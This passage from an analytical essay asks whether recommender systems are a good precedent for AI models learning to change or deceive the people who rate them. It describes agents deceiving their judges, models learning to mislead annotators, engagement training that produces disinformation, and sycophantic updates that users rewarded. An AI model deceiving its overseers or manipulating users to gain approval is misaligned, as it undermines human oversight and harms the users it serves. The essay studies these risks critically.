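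In both cases, the agent deceives the judge about the work. Neither case shows an agent changing what the judge wants, as a recommender does when it changes someone's tastes. The judge could still change more slowly. After approving twenty good reports, a person might stop reading them closely and begin to approve worse work. These experiments are too short to show such a change.

The premise about the record is weaker for agents than for recommenders. The user of the booking assistant sees no error, but the tool's log contains one, and the company can ask the airline whether a ticket exists. There is no such outside record of what Ruth would have wanted without her app. Approval is therefore easier to audit when the work has a checkable result than when the result is advice or a judgement. Even under MONA, an agent could gain by making its plans look good to the overseer.

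### Differences that strengthen or weaken the comparison

Recommenders can only select from what other people have made, but assistants can write new material, including false posts. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to write for simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the social media simulation, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Such behaviour emerged even when El and Zou told the models to be truthful.

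Assistants can also learn more about one person. A user might tell an assistant about her marriage, health and fears in a single evening, while a recommender has to infer such things from clicks. Williams's model needed only a short description to select whom to encourage. But auditors can read what an assistant says, and they can find a false claim in a transcript more easily than the combined effect of a hundred individually harmless videos.

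Assistants get much less feedback than recommenders. A recommender learns something from nearly every item it shows, but users gave Meta's assistant a heart about once in a thousand messages. With so little data, it would be harder for an assistant to learn that a reply in March led to better ratings in June.

Companies can also train the annotators who judge an assistant and check their work, which they don't do for users who click thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues had three annotators assess the same pairs of replies and found that unanimous judgments were much better for testing a reward model than one annotator's judgments. But annotators share many weaknesses with users, and models in Wen's study learned to mislead annotators.

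Developers often freeze the reward model during a round of training, and this difference weakens the comparison most. No real user reads the replies the model scores, so a reply can't earn reward by changing a user's preferences. The frozen reward model works like Everitt's frozen preference model and risks the same lock-in if developers never refresh it. Freezing gives incomplete protection because the reward model learned from people's reactions to earlier versions of the system, and because companies refit the reward model and choose between versions of the system in live tests. Training with simulated users who react, as in Zhang's experiment, removes the protection within each conversation, since the reward depends on how the simulated user feels at the end.

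### Whether the recommender case is strong enough

A sceptic can object that recommenders are too poorly documented to be a precedent for other systems. No public study appears to show that a deployed recommender learned to change its users because doing so increased its reward. Williams and colleagues write that research has already shown empirically that recommenders have an incentive to change users, and cite studies by Carroll and by Kasirzadeh and Evans. Both studies are simulations in which the designers decided how users react, so if the warning about assistants rests on them, it is a hypothesis supported by another hypothesis.

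The sceptic can add that companies running large recommenders have had years of data and strong commercial reasons to find any profitable strategy. If changing users' preferences were profitable and easy for a recommender to learn, clear signs of it might have emerged by now.

One reply is that we can conclude little from the missing evidence, because outsiders can't run the necessary test without a company's help. Another is that the premises can be tested directly on assistants, whatever happened with recommenders. Meta's farewells and OpenAI's withdrawn update involved real products, and in both cases user reactions rewarded behaviour the developers did not want. In OpenAI's case, the problem did not show up in the ratings.

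The reply convincingly shows that training on feedback reinforces whatever gets approval, including behaviour that serves people badly. It does not establish the stronger claim that a system will learn to change the people who judge it because changing them earns more approval. The evidence from real users of assistants concerns wishes and habits they already had. The examples of a model gaining approval by changing a user's decision come from simulations, as they do for recommenders.
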